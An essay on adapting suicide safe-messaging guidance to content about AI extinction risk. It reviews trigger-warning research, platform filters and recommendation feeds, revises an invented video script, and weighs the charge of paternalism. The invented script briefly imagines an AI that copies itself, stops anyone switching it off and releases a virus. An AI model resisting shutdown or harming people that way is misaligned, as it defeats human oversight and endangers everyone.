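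Readers disagreed sharply about whether this helped. One said the post's many upvotes made them feel as if they were going crazy, and that it would make them neither happier nor more productive. Another said it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment themselves, because they now realised the experts had no solution. They planned to set aside four days to see if they could make progress. A third wasn't discouraged, saying that Yudkowsky "is not a god", and was rather happy about the chance to help save the world.

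A commenter who replied to the second reader expected the post to demotivate many others and psychologically harm some of them. The commenter still didn't think Yudkowsky should have kept it to himself, because they valued honesty and a range of opinions enough to accept those effects.

Comments like these show that the same post can energise one person and crush another. They don't show how many people it helped or hurt, because anyone it left in despair was probably less likely to join a long discussion. People with technical skills, free time and a community in which to use them are more likely to be energised. A post that works for them can affect other readers quite differently when it spreads.

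The post's form was also confusing, and one reader took a long time to work out whether it expressed Yudkowsky's real views or a kind of thought experiment. Regular readers may enjoy this ambiguity, but someone who is already frightened could spend a night worrying about it. Yudkowsky could have kept the same estimate and proposal under a title that described what he wanted people to do.

### When the author thinks action is nearly futile

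Some of the post's supporters liked it because it criticised two habits they had seen among people worried about AI: saying false things for strategic reasons, and adopting optimistic assumptions because the pessimistic ones seem to leave nothing to do. Their criticism is reasonable and applies to safe messaging too. If an author thinks action is almost certain to fail, a cheerful list of things to do could deceive readers even if every item on it is true, because it implies the author has some confidence that those actions will help.

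The simplest solution is to state the odds alongside the recommended action. "I think we'll probably fail, and this is what I think would help most" gives readers something to do without misleading them. Admitting that an action is unreliable needn't make the message ineffective. In the experiments that Bigsby and Albarracín collected, fear appeals that cast doubt on the recommended action still had an effect of 0.23, no worse than appeals that didn't say whether the action worked. These doubts ranged from reminders that condoms sometimes fail to prevent HIV to outright statements that the recommended action won't protect people. But they concerned only the specific action recommended, so the result doesn't cover messages claiming that no action will work.

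An effort can also be "nearly futile" without being pointless. Suppose an author thinks that catastrophe is 95% likely and that a campaign by a million people would lower that to 94%. The campaign would almost certainly not change the outcome, but with more than 8 billion people alive, it would save about 80 million lives on average, or 80 per campaigner. The numbers are invented, and the calculation is dangerous for depressed readers, who may conclude that taking an evening off lets people die. It is safer to explain what the whole campaign might achieve, ask for one limited thing, and say that people can stop there.

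Authors who believe that no action by anyone would help should ask how they know. That belief covers every law, treaty and technical discovery anyone might come up with, so it is much harder to support than a high estimate of the danger. Many well-informed people disagree with it, including some who put the risk of extinction at 10% or 20%. Spreading this belief can also help make it true, since a political solution needs people who think one is possible. "I can't see anything that would work" is more accurate than "nothing will work", and it leaves room for the author to be wrong.

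An author who has considered all this and still believes that nothing will work shouldn't invent a hopeful action. They can instead help readers live with that belief. Talking to a friend, seeing a doctor about lost sleep and spending time on things that matter can all improve someone's life, whether or not AI causes human extinction. This advice is honest as long as the author doesn't present it as a way to prevent extinction.

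The objection still has some force in this last case. The author believes the hopeless message, so no rewording can remove the hopelessness cue without changing what they say. They can still decide how often to repeat it, whether to put it in the headline, and what to put next to it. If they think people need the information, perhaps to decide whether to save for retirement or have children, safe messaging can only make it somewhat less harmful to hear.

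## Content warnings, filters and limits on repeated exposure

An author who can't make a message less frightening can still try to influence who sees it and how often. A content warning describes what is coming and lets people decide whether to continue. A filter or age limit keeps certain content from certain people, either at their request or because a platform decided to. A limit on repetition lets anyone watch a video about extinction but stops a platform from showing them ten more right afterwards.

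Researchers have tested warnings far more thoroughly than the other two tools, and the results are mostly disappointing.

### The evidence on warnings

*Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* (Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis, 2024) says content warnings are meant to help people either prepare for the content, so that it upsets them less, or avoid it altogether. Most researchers call them "trigger warnings" because the earliest ones were for people with traumatic memories.

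Victoria Bridgland, a psychologist at Flinders University, and two colleagues pooled 12 studies of whether warnings achieve either purpose. Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* gives the effect sizes from their 2022 preprint, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* gives the number of studies that measured each outcome in the 2023 published version.

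| Outcome | Studies | Effect size (d) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress after the content | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Distress between the warning and the content | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Avoiding the content | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding the content | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

Warnings made no real difference to how upset people were afterwards, and the interval is narrow enough to rule out a useful average benefit. People who got a warning felt worse beforehand. The effect of 0.43 means that the average person with a warning was more anxious than about 67% of people without one, although the interval runs from almost no effect to a large one. This anxiety is brief, but it isn't offset by less distress afterwards. *A nervous wait* reports three studies in which people became more anxious when they saw the screens that Instagram puts over upsetting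 pictures, whether or not they also saw the pictures.

People viewed the content at about the same rate with or without a warning. The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*, a commentary on the meta-analysis, notes that in some of the studies warnings made people more likely to look. Warnings also didn't affect how well people understood a text, so a warning at the top of an article about AI probably won't make the argument harder to follow.

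Most of these results come from single-session studies of Western adults. A bigger problem in applying them to AI catastrophe is that Bridgland and her colleagues included only warnings about memories or emotions connected with people's past experiences, and nobody has lived through human extinction. They left out general notices such as film age ratings. Warnings about AI catastrophe content probably still make people anxious while they wait for it, because people can dread something that has never happened to them, but nobody has tested this.

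Warnings don't seem to work any better for vulnerable people. *Helping or Harming?* describes a trial in which 451 trauma survivors read passages from world literature, some with warnings and some without. The warnings showed no sign of helping, even among participants who probably had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Sevincer and colleagues cite other research in which warnings made people with severe PTSD symptoms more anxious about the material itself. There is less research on depression, but in *To look or not to look*, people with more depressive symptoms were no more likely than others to leave a picture blurred.

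### Why people look anyway

Bridgland later studied how people respond to warnings outside the laboratory. According to Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week of the warnings they saw on social media, and nearly 90% of those who saw one still looked at the content. Dolan (2025) reports in *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates* that about 11% consistently avoided the content and more than a third always looked. Roughly half must therefore have looked at some things and skipped others. Just under half of the participants saw any warnings, so these percentages describe fewer than 131 people.

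People with more symptoms of PTSD, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid the content. They were more likely to report seeing warnings, perhaps because they spend more time in places that use them.

The diaries can't show that warnings attract people, because they include no comparison with the same content shown without a warning. But more than half of the participants said they looked out of curiosity, and Bridgland thinks that short, vague warnings provoke that curiosity. Someone who sees only "TW" ("trigger warning") may want to find out what they are missing.

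*Beyond the blur* (Simister, 2024) tested this explanation with a simulated Instagram feed. Participants uncovered pictures most often when the screen gave no information about them, and least often when it described them. So a writer can reduce the temptation by naming the subject.

Bridgland and her colleagues have another explanation for why warnings don't prepare people. Warnings typically tell people that they may feel distressed, but not what to do about it. *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* (2025) reports two studies that added coping instructions. In the first, participants learned to distract themselves or to think about a picture in a less upsetting way (reappraisal), and they felt less distress when the screen told them to use either technique. In the second, participants were randomly assigned to see a distraction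 instruction or no instruction, and the instruction again reduced distress.

Reappraisal seems more suitable than distraction for a 40-minute argument about AI. Distraction may work for a picture that someone glances at, but a viewer can't follow a long argument while thinking about something else. The statement "This is one researcher's estimate, and other experts disagree with it" is often true, and it gives a frightened viewer another way to think about what they are hearing. It is not known whether this would reduce their distress.

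### How specific a notice should be

Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues (2026), in *How to Design a Trigger Warning*, conclude that warnings work best when they describe both the content and the emotions it may provoke. Setionago (2026), in *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response*, describes one of their trials, in which 143 healthy adults watched a 12-minute film that included violence and a fatal car accident. Before the film, one group read a detailed warning, another read a vague one saying the film might be distressing, and a third saw only an age rating.

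People who read a vague warning, a detailed warning or only an age rating before watching the film were about equally anxious afterwards. But over the next three days, the vague-warning group had more unwanted memories of the film than the detailed-warning group. The age-rating group had no such increase, so the vague warning may have been worse than no warning. Willems and colleagues suggest that it left people looking out for an unknown threat. The result needs repeating because a typical group had fewer than 50 people and overall distress did not differ between groups.

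In *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024), detailed descriptions of pictures made people more anxious, while brief descriptions did not, so a longer warning isn't necessarily better.

The two findings are compatible if a notice names the subject without giving further detail, as in "This video discusses human extinction." "Some viewers may find this disturbing" is vague, and a notice listing a biological attack, a drone war and mass starvation would itself be distressing.

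### Notices as information

A specific notice can be worth including even if it doesn't reduce distress, because people may want to choose what they watch and when. In the survey by Sevincer and colleagues, 83% of 198 German students thought lecturers should give warnings before upsetting material. Their beliefs about the effects didn't match the evidence well. Most (60%) correctly expected a warning to make them feel worse beforehand, but 31% thought it would make the material itself less upsetting, and 44% thought it would help them understand it. Almost half (48%) thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material, and 71% thought it would lead others to, so some may have wanted warnings mainly for other people's sake.

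It is less clear that warnings make people feel respected. In the film trial, participants who saw warnings reported a strong sense of respect and autonomy, but so did those who saw only an age rating, so the warnings may not have been the cause.

The experiments may also miss one benefit of warnings, which is that they let people postpone content rather than avoid it for good. *Difficulties Encountered by People With Depression and Anxiety on the Web* quotes a participant who sometimes saw something upsetting while scrolling before work. It could lower their mood so much that they couldn't do their job and their employer sent them home. That person might be willing to watch a video about extinction on a free evening, but not before work.

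A podcast about AI and jobs that starts discussing extinction after half an hour needs a content notice, which can give the start and end times of that part so that listeners can skip it. A video called "AI Could Kill Us All" hardly needs one, because the title already makes the subject clear.

In a commentary in The Mental Elf, people who help write guidelines for young people on discussing suicide online worry that warnings can become a formality. They argue that how people share distressing information matters more than whether it carries a warning. A video that tells viewers to give up is still harmful, even with a specific warning above it.

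### Filters and age limits

A filter spares people from making that choice every time. Instagram's *Updates to the Sensitive Content Control* describes a setting with three levels, "Less", "Standard" and "More". People under 18 can't choose "More". According to Instagram, the setting affects only posts from accounts that a person doesn't follow, so someone who chose "Less" but followed an AI safety campaigner would still see that campaigner's posts. Instagram may have changed these options since then.

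Few people use content controls. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Are content controls the answer to helping people curate their online feeds* cites a figure of 26% and describes two trials the team ran with Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. When a simulated platform preselected "All content types", 15% of people switched to "Reduced sensitive content". When it preselected the reduced option, 42% chose it. This comparison is only exploratory, because the team ran the second version separately, after the main trial. Only about one in ten people changed their choice later. In the other trial, the most effective reminder came after people had seen something sensitive, but only 23% then checked their settings.

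A filter that people have to find and turn on will miss most of the vulnerable audience. A platform could reach more of them by turning the filter on for everyone, but it would first have to decide whether the filter should cover AI catastrophe content.

Tubefilter's *TikTok is cleaning up the For You Page* (2024) reports that TikTok decided to keep several kinds of video out of its main recommendation feed, including "statements of hopelessness". TikTok probably had personal despair in mind, because it listed such statements under "sadness", alongside sad quotes. Read literally, though, the phrase also covers a video saying that AI will kill everyone and nobody can stop it. The wording may have changed since then, because TikTok's *Community Guidelines* (2026) announced another update for 24 September 2026.

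British law is more explicit about what platforms must keep from children. Childnet's *Taking a closer look at the Ofcom Children's Codes* (2025) explains that since July 2025, sites where children risk seeing pornography or harmful content about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders have had to check users' ages. AI catastrophe content isn't on that list. Ofcom's *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025) also lists content from which platforms must protect children in the age groups at risk. This second list includes realistic depictions of serious violence, so a dramatised drone massacre might count because of its images, regardless of its message about AI.

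The law also has an open category for other content that poses "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children". Ofcom's *The causes and impacts of online harms to children* puts "content that promotes depression, hopelessness and despair" in this category, particularly because of its effects when children see a lot of it. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to covering hopelessness cues. A news report of Evan Hubinger's estimate shouldn't fall under it, since reporting a danger doesn't promote despair, but a stream of videos telling teenagers that there is no point in finishing school because AI will kill them all plausibly would.

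Age is a crude way to decide who sees content about AI extinction. A limit at 18 would shut out a healthy 17-year-old who wants to work on the problem. It would also do nothing for a depressed adult or for people over 60, among whom Jo found reports of particularly high AI anxiety. A filter by topic would block parliamentary debates as well as doom-laden videos, and its users could miss important news. tcelferact raised this worry when someone proposed filter tags on the Effective Altruism Forum.

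### Repeated exposure

Most people can probably recover from one frightening video, but someone who sees several every day may not have time to, which is why Ofcom emphasises volume. WHO similarly advises editors not to keep repeating suicide stories, though partly to prevent imitation.

The evidence that heavy exposure to bad news causes lasting distress is weaker than it might seem. Many people in the German survey of climate distress blamed the news for making them feel depressed, but people aren't always right about why they feel bad. Bridgland told Dolan that deliberately binging on negative content to the point of distress is probably a sign of an underlying problem that needs therapy. Low mood could easily lead people to scroll more, and the scrolling could then make their mood worse.

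An experiment could separate the two by randomly assigning people to see AI catastrophe content every day for a few weeks, or asking regular viewers to stop, and then measuring their mood and hopelessness. The research on warnings can't separate them because nearly all of it takes place in single sessions. Bridgland and her colleagues acknowledge that small effects might add up over time.

There is better evidence that recommendation feeds cause repetition. Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, set up 30 new TikTok accounts and had AI programs run them for seven days. Each program searched for mental health content, either by expressing distress or looking for help, and then engaged with the recommended videos, avoided them or watched passively.

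Mental health content soon made up about 45% of daily recommendations for accounts that engaged with it, compared with roughly 11% to 20% for the others. The accounts received 8,727 videos in total, or about 42 each per day, so an engaged account would have received around 19 mental health videos a day and the others five to eight. Searching for help rather than expressing distress changed the mix of videos more than the number, and a few potentially harmful videos still appeared.

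Jamie and colleagues controlled how each account behaved, so they can show that engagement causes a feed to fill with similar content, but not that this harms anyone, because no person was watching. Real users may also find it difficult to clear this content from their feeds. In an interview with The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a woman said videos about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) had led her to a diagnosis that improved her life, but she then couldn't get them off her feed, even by scrolling past them.

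A feed might well treat AI catastrophe content the same way. Someone who watches a video about extinction to the end out of terror gives a recommendation system much the same data as someone who enjoyed it. Repeating the audit with searches about AI extinction would take 30 accounts and a week.

YouTube already limits repetition for teenagers in other areas. YouTube's *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and pre-teens* explains that since late 2023 it has recommended certain videos less often when they may be fine on their own but harmful in bulk. There are now six categories:

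- videos that compare physical features and idealise some types
- videos that idealise particular fitness levels or body weights
- social aggression, such as intimidation
- videos that portray teenagers as cruel or encourage them to ridicule others
- delinquency or negative behaviour
- unrealistic or bad financial advice

None of these covers AI catastrophe. YouTube justifies the limits mainly by how repeated messages about ideal bodies and behaviour affect what teenagers believe about themselves, so it would need a different argument to add extinction. It also gives no figures on whether the limits have helped anyone. But the approach suits AI catastrophe content better than a filter does, because every video stays up and a teenager can still search for it. (Critics may call even this suppression.)

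### What authors, editors and platforms can change

| | Author | Editor | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Name the subject at the start and say when the part about extinction begins | Put the notice in newsletters and previews as well as above the article | Keep the notice attached when people share the post |
| Filter or age limit | Label the content accurately | Decide whether it belongs in an edition for children | Choose the categories and the default setting |
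| Repetition | Post new material only when there is something new to say | Avoid running the same warning again and again | Limit how many similar videos appear in a row |

Authors have the most control over the warning, but it can be lost when someone cuts a 30-second clip from a long video. Even a spoken warning is lost if the clip starts after it. The most frightening passage should therefore make sense by itself, with the speaker's uncertainty and any advice close to the estimate.

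Platforms have the most control over repeated exposure. Once Jacob Coxon's post had spread, Coxon couldn't stop X from showing it to the same frightened person five times, along with hundreds of replies. Authors can at least tell viewers that watching one AI catastrophe video to the end may bring more, and suggest skipping the next few. Evidence from TikTok suggests that skipping would reduce the number of these videos viewers see but not eliminate them.

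## A worked example: revising a video about AI extinction

An invented script for a short online video shows how these practices change a warning. The researcher in it is fictional, and the audience is the general public, including teenagers. The original version is deliberately frightening and partly false, so some readers may prefer to read only the revision in the right-hand column.

| Part | Original | Revised |
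|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Will Kill Us All by 2036 | Could AI Cause Human Extinction by 2036? One Researcher Says 20% |
| Notice | None | "This video is about the risk that AI causes human extinction." |
| Opening | Children in a playground, fading to black. "Think of everyone you love. In ten years they'll all be dead." | The researcher at work. "Some of the people who build AI think it could kill everyone." |
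| Estimate | "A researcher at a leading AI company says there's a 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2036." | The same sentence, then: "The same estimate leaves an 80% chance that it doesn't happen by then. Nobody can measure those odds, and other experts' guesses are far higher or far lower." |
| Reasons | "Companies are racing to build machines smarter than any of us, and nobody knows how to make those machines do what we want. One of them could copy itself and stop anyone from switching it off." | No change |
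| Scenario | Bodies in a hospital corridor. "Then it releases a virus, and we die without ever knowing why." | A laboratory. "For example, it could design a virus that spreads faster than doctors can respond." |
| Prospects | "It's inevitable. Nobody can stop it." | "This isn't inevitable. Researchers are working on safeguards, and governments could make companies slow down. But the companies are under pressure to move fast, and nobody knows whether the safeguards will be ready in time." |
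| Ending | A clock counts down to zero. "Enjoy the time you have left." | "Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning AI like this. Whatever you think of that idea, you can write to your own representative, and one letter is enough." |
| Support | None | "If you're too scared to sleep, talk to someone you trust. If you're thinking about suicide, the link below has people you can call or text now." |

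The 20% figure is invented, but it isn't unusual. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 20%, but gives no timeframe.

### The changes one by one

The original title states as fact something the researcher thinks probably won't happen. Changing it loses no information, follows WHO's advice against sensational headlines, and removes a hopelessness cue. The evidence for a benefit is thin, because the main studies of suicide coverage don't separate the effect of a headline from that of the story. The new title may also attract fewer viewers, which is a real drawback for a video meant as a warning. However, WHO cites some evidence that people often share helpful digital content more than sensational content, though it comes from a study of suicide news.

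The notice is a content warning. The experiments suggest that it won't make the video less upsetting, but it can help people choose when to watch. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder came across the extinction warnings on her phone, a block from the school where she had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye. Kinder knew the field, having founded an organisation that studies AI's effect on jobs, but she said she reacted "as a mother". A notice might have let her save the posts for later. The revised title already gives most viewers this choice, so the notice is mainly for people whose app plays the video before they have read the title.

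Kinder also thought of her children without being told to. The playground and the line about loved ones add fear but no information, and "they'll all be dead" contradicts the estimate that follows it. The closest existing guidance is WHO's advice on pictures, but it is based on research about images of suicidal acts. Nobody knows whether imagined scenes of extinction stay in people's memory the way those images can.

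The revision keeps the estimate word for word and adds two sentences, following the CDC's advice to say what officials don't know. Axios quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who has given an estimate himself, as saying that anyone who gives such odds is "just making a wild guess". The 80% is the estimate subtracted from 100%, but it needs the words "by then" because the researcher may think the danger continues after 2036. Nobody has tested whether the additions reduce distress.

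The event at Harvard is mildly reassuring for campaigners who worry that so much doubt would weaken the warning. It included a two-sided conversation as well as a talk, and Kestin and Soares report that the median attendee's estimate of the risk still rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. There was no one-sided event to compare it with, so the conversation may have reduced the effect somewhat.

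The revision loses something only in the scenario. "Spreads faster than doctors can respond" is accurate but abstract, and some viewers won't understand it without a picture. But the bodies in the corridor are an artist's guess about an event that may never happen, and showing them implies more knowledge of the future than anyone has. The evidence for cutting them is again indirect. An author who thinks viewers need a picture could use footage from a real epidemic, labeled with its date and place, and leave out the dead.

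The script needs to drop the claim of inevitability even if one rejects safe messaging guidelines, because an event with a 20% chance isn't inevitable. The writer may have meant that there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be uncontrollable, and that if it does, nobody will be able to stop it. That view is coherent, but the script should then state it in full. On that view, people could still prevent the outcome by deciding not to build the AI.

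Replacing that line follows the advice on hopelessness cues. Hopelessness predicts suicidal thoughts, but no trial has shown that removing such a line from an AI video protects anyone. The new line is no more optimistic than the facts justify, and the revised script includes obstacles as well as remedies. Axios mentions work on kill switches and a RAND report with nine ways to keep bad actors from using AI to make bioweapons, but also notes that investors want speed and that competitors in China are building powerful models too.

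The new ending provides efficacy information, which makes fear appeals more persuasive, though nobody has tested whether it also reduces distress. Sanders had proposed a ban by September, according to Axios, and the script mentions it because a letter about an actual proposal is more likely to matter than a general plea. The script doesn't tell viewers to support the ban, and it asks for one letter so that an anxious teenager doesn't feel responsible for the whole world.

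Viewers can find more in the video's description. 80,000 Hours made a real video about the same danger, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, and its page offers ways to learn relevant skills and find work in the field. The page also links to several critiques of the book the video discusses. The career advice is of little use to most 15-year-olds, but the critiques could help a frightened one because they show that informed people disagree.

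The last addition is a link to support, which probably helps a small share of the people who see it. WHO thinks support information works better at the beginning of a story than at the end. That makes sense for a story about suicide, but a crisis number in the first seconds of a video about AI could imply that suicidal thoughts are a normal reaction to the subject. A reasonable compromise is to put the link at the top of the description, where viewers can see it from the start, and mention it aloud at the end.

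The comments need attention too, because teenagers will discuss the video there and some may mention suicide. A moderator could link to the #chatsafe guidelines, which Orygen, an Australian youth mental health organisation, publishes for people aged 12 to 25 who talk about suicide and self-harm online. Orygen included only advice that a panel of young people and a panel of suicide-prevention experts agreed on. Anyone writing guidelines for AI catastrophe content could do the same.

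The revision's main drawback is its length. The original has 91 spoken words and the revision about 210, so a video of roughly 35 seconds becomes one of nearly a minute and a half. If the video must stay short, the author can instead delete the opening, the claim of inevitability and the last line from the original. That leaves 67 words, with the estimate, the date and the reasons intact, and the support link can go in the description.

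### Sorting the WHO recommendations

For AI catastrophe content that doesn't mention a real suicide, three of the fourteen WHO recommendations can stay as they are, seven need changing, and four don't apply.

| WHO recommendation | Transfers? | Version for AI catastrophe content |
|---|---|---|
| Say where to find help | As it stands | List a few services and check their details regularly |
| Avoid sensational headlines | As it stands | Don't turn an estimate into a certainty |
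| Recognise that the work can affect journalists | As it stands | Offer support to people who cover extinction for weeks |
| Give accurate facts about suicide and prevention | With changes | Give accurate facts about the danger and what might reduce it |
| Tell stories of coping | With changes | Show people living with the fear, without implying that the danger has passed |
| Take care when interviewing bereaved or suicidal people | With changes | Take similar care with people who describe their own terror |
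| Avoid top placement and repetition | With changes | Lead with real news, but don't keep repeating it |
| Avoid sensationalising, romanticising or normalising suicide | With changes | Don't make the end of the world look glamorous, or giving up look normal |
| Avoid giving a single cause | With changes | Don't blame someone's breakdown on fear of AI alone |
| Leave out photographs, recordings and links | With changes | Leave out imagined scenes of mass death, but link to sources |
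| Take care with celebrity deaths | No | No death to report |
| Leave out the method | No | No act to copy |
| Leave out the place | No | No place to protect |
| Leave out details of a note | No | No note |

WHO advises keeping the word "suicide" out of most headlines, but "extinction" should stay in the video's title because it tells people what they are about to watch. WHO also discourages links to suicidal material on social media, but a writer who quotes Jacob Coxon's resignation post should link to it so that readers can check the wording. The post resembles a suicide note only in being a parting message, and its contents are newsworthy.

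WHO's advice on interviews applies well to a teenager who agrees to describe panic attacks about AI on camera. WHO tells journalists to discuss the personal consequences of wide publicity beforehand, protect the person's privacy, and, if possible, show them the piece before it is published. For stories of coping, it suggests featuring several people and not making anyone a hero, since a heroic recovery can seem out of reach to someone in crisis.

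### Should extinction be the top story?

WHO's advice on placement is the hardest to adapt. Readers lose very little when a suicide story is moved to an inside page, because most of them have no decision to make about a stranger's death.

A credible threat to everyone is different because voters need to know about it to decide what their governments should do. If astronomers announced a 20% chance that an asteroid would destroy the Earth in 2036, no sensible editor would put the story on page 12. A rule that gave less prominence to more frightening news would hide the most important stories. Preventing imitation justifies the rule, but here there is no imitation to prevent. Distress is still a reason for restraint, but it is too weak to justify burying the news.

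AI estimates come from judgement, unlike an asteroid's odds, which would come from measurements of its orbit. That is a reason to say so near the top of the story and to consider who is speaking. Evan Hubinger's estimate deserved the front page because the head of a safety team at a leading AI company was contradicting the industry's usual public tone. Axios also lists Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, at 99.99%, but an estimate isn't front-page news each time the same person repeats it.

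WHO's advice against repetition is therefore worth keeping, but its advice against top placement isn't. An editor can lead with a warning on the day it comes out and return to it when there is new evidence, a new law or a serious reply. Running the same estimate every morning for two weeks, or keeping a live blog of reactions to it, mostly adds exposure. A fixed limit on coverage wouldn't make sense, because a public debate about AI needs far more coverage than a single death.

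A prominent story can still have a careful headline. The Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all (if the worst fears come true)* is calmer than its headline. It explains that nobody can calculate the odds scientifically and that today's systems can't take control from humanity. The headline "How AI could cause human extinction, and what might prevent it" would describe it equally well. WHO suggests that reporters work with whoever writes their headlines.

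### An author who thinks extinction is nearly certain

The revised script suits someone who believes the 20% estimate. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 97% can't honestly use all of it, and "this isn't inevitable" would sound evasive coming from them, even if it is strictly true.

Such authors are often less absolute than their titles. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, that the title isn't meant to convey "complete certitude". They compare the title to shouting a warning at a friend who is about to do something deadly. Their forecast is also conditional, since they expect people to die "if the international community doesn't intervene".

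The condition affects the numbers. As an invented example, suppose an author thinks extinction is 97% likely if companies build superintelligence, and sees a 10% chance of a treaty that prevents anyone from building it. If the treaty would remove the danger, the overall chance of extinction is 90% of 97%, or about 87%. The author is still very pessimistic, but can say exactly what would have to change.

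The author could title the video "Why I Think AI Will Probably Kill Everyone, and What Could Still Stop It". The author could state the estimate as "If companies keep going, I think there's a 97% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036. Many experts give much lower odds, and I think they're wrong." Viewers would then learn about the disagreement without the author pretending to be undecided. The author could also replace "this isn't inevitable" with "I expect us to fail, but a treaty could stop this, and I'd like you to ask for one."

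Yudkowsky and Soares do something similar. Chapter 14 of their book, "Where There's Life, There's Hope", argues for delaying superintelligence. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, reviewed the book and was less optimistic than they are that a delay could change the outcome, though it couldn't judge much of their argument that everyone will die.

The author can also cut the frightening images without saying anything false. If they want to keep a scenario, they can label it as one. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II* that the extinction story in their book "isn't a prediction" and that the future could go many other ways. An author can be confident about the outcome but unsure how it would happen, just as a weak chess player can expect to lose to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat them.

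Advice on coping requires more care, because what helps the author may not help the audience. Yudkowsky describes three methods in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*: refusing to act out the cliché of someone driven mad by doom, remembering that the end of the world isn't about him, and deciding to stay sane. He warns that people who regard going insane as the natural response may make it more likely, which is a good reason not to tell viewers that they must be terrified. But he expects almost nobody to be able to copy his methods, and he calls sanity a "skill issue", which a depressed teenager could easily hear as blame. He also says that medication may be the better answer when the problem is someone's brain chemistry. Any video that borrows from him should include this.

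*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* compares humanity's position to a terminal illness. The comparison may comfort adults who share the belief, but in a public video, "we are all terminal" can make viewers feel hopeless. If it's true, the author could instead say, "I live as if I'd had a very bad prognosis, and I still enjoy my life," which describes the author's own experience without telling a 14-year-old viewer that they are terminal too.

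A speech in *For Every Ailment* may be a better model. Gretta, a former therapist, spoke at a winter gathering about living with dread and told the audience that she works at MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded. She acknowledged that some listeners thought catastrophe almost certain, while others didn't believe in it and feared different disasters. She also admitted that she hadn't completely worked out how to cope herself. An author can address a mixed audience this way at any level of pessimism.

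The support line needs no changes, because "talk to someone you trust" implies nothing about the odds of extinction. Many authors who are nearly certain of extinction could also sincerely add, "Don't leave school or spend your savings because of this video." If the author is wrong, a viewer who did either would have to live with the consequences. An author who thinks leaving school would be wise can't sincerely say this, but can still ask viewers to talk to somebody before they decide.

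## The objection that safe messaging is paternalistic

The new version of the video script keeps the estimate and the reasons, but an adult who learned why someone had rewritten it might still resent that a stranger had decided how much fear they could take. Whether this is paternalism depends on the definition, and philosophers tend to use the word more narrowly than people who make this complaint.

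### What counts as paternalism

The usual starting point is the definition that the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person acts paternalistically towards another if three things are true:

1. The act, or the failure to act, interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy (their ability to run their own life).
2. The other person hasn't consented.
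3. The only reason for it is a belief that it will make the other person better off or keep them from harm.

Lying clearly meets the first condition, and so does withholding information that a person has a right to. A doctor who tells a dying patient that nothing is wrong, so that the patient won't become depressed, meets all three.

Soft and hard paternalists disagree about when such interference is justified. John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to walk across a damaged bridge who can't understand a shouted warning. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him anyway. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes the soft view as allowing interference only when a choice isn't substantially voluntary.

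A soft paternalist might intervene when someone has mistaken a 20% estimate of extinction for a certainty, or is too ill to weigh what they read. Depression alone doesn't show that a person can't decide what to read or watch. Safe messaging doesn't require anyone to keep a frightening forecast from a well-informed adult who wants to hear it, which only a hard paternalist would do.

### Which practices are paternalistic

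| Practice | Does it interfere with an adult's choices? | Is it paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Support link | No, people can ignore it | No |
| Content warning | No, it adds information | No |
| Filter that people turn on themselves | No, they chose it | No |
| Calmer tone or title | Not if the meaning stays the same | Only if it misleads |
| Leaving out an invented scene | No, nobody has a right to it | No |
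| Hiding or lowering an estimate | Yes, if the audience has a right to know it | Yes, if the aim is to protect them |
| Age limit | Only through age checks | Yes, towards minors |

Dworkin writes that a warning label on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with any smoker's liberty or autonomy. A content warning is similar, and a support link is even less intrusive.

Changes of tone are harder to classify because wording affects decisions. Patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die, although the two statements are equivalent. Some philosophers think it is wrong to exploit this weakness, even for someone's own good. An author exploits it by describing a 20% risk only as "an 80% chance that we'll be fine", or by mentioning only the 20%. The revised script gives both numbers, which is probably the best an author can do.

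Authors can also be open about what they have changed. A video's description could say, "I left out images of people dying because they would be guesses and they badly frighten some viewers." Explaining the change might not make it less effective. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a preselected option influenced people just as much after researchers told them why it was there.

An author can have several motives for leaving something out. If an author cuts the bodies in the hospital corridor partly because nobody knows what an AI catastrophe would look like, the cut doesn't meet the third condition. But accuracy gives no reason to cut the estimate itself.

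A cut also affects everyone who watches, although it is meant to protect only a few. Dworkin calls paternalism "impure" when it interferes with more people than it protects. Most viewers of a softened video aren't being treated like children, since nobody made the change for their sake. They could instead object to losing something for the benefit of strangers. People often accept such a loss when it is small, as when a filmmaker leaves out flashing lights that could cause seizures in a few viewers.

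### Adults and grim information

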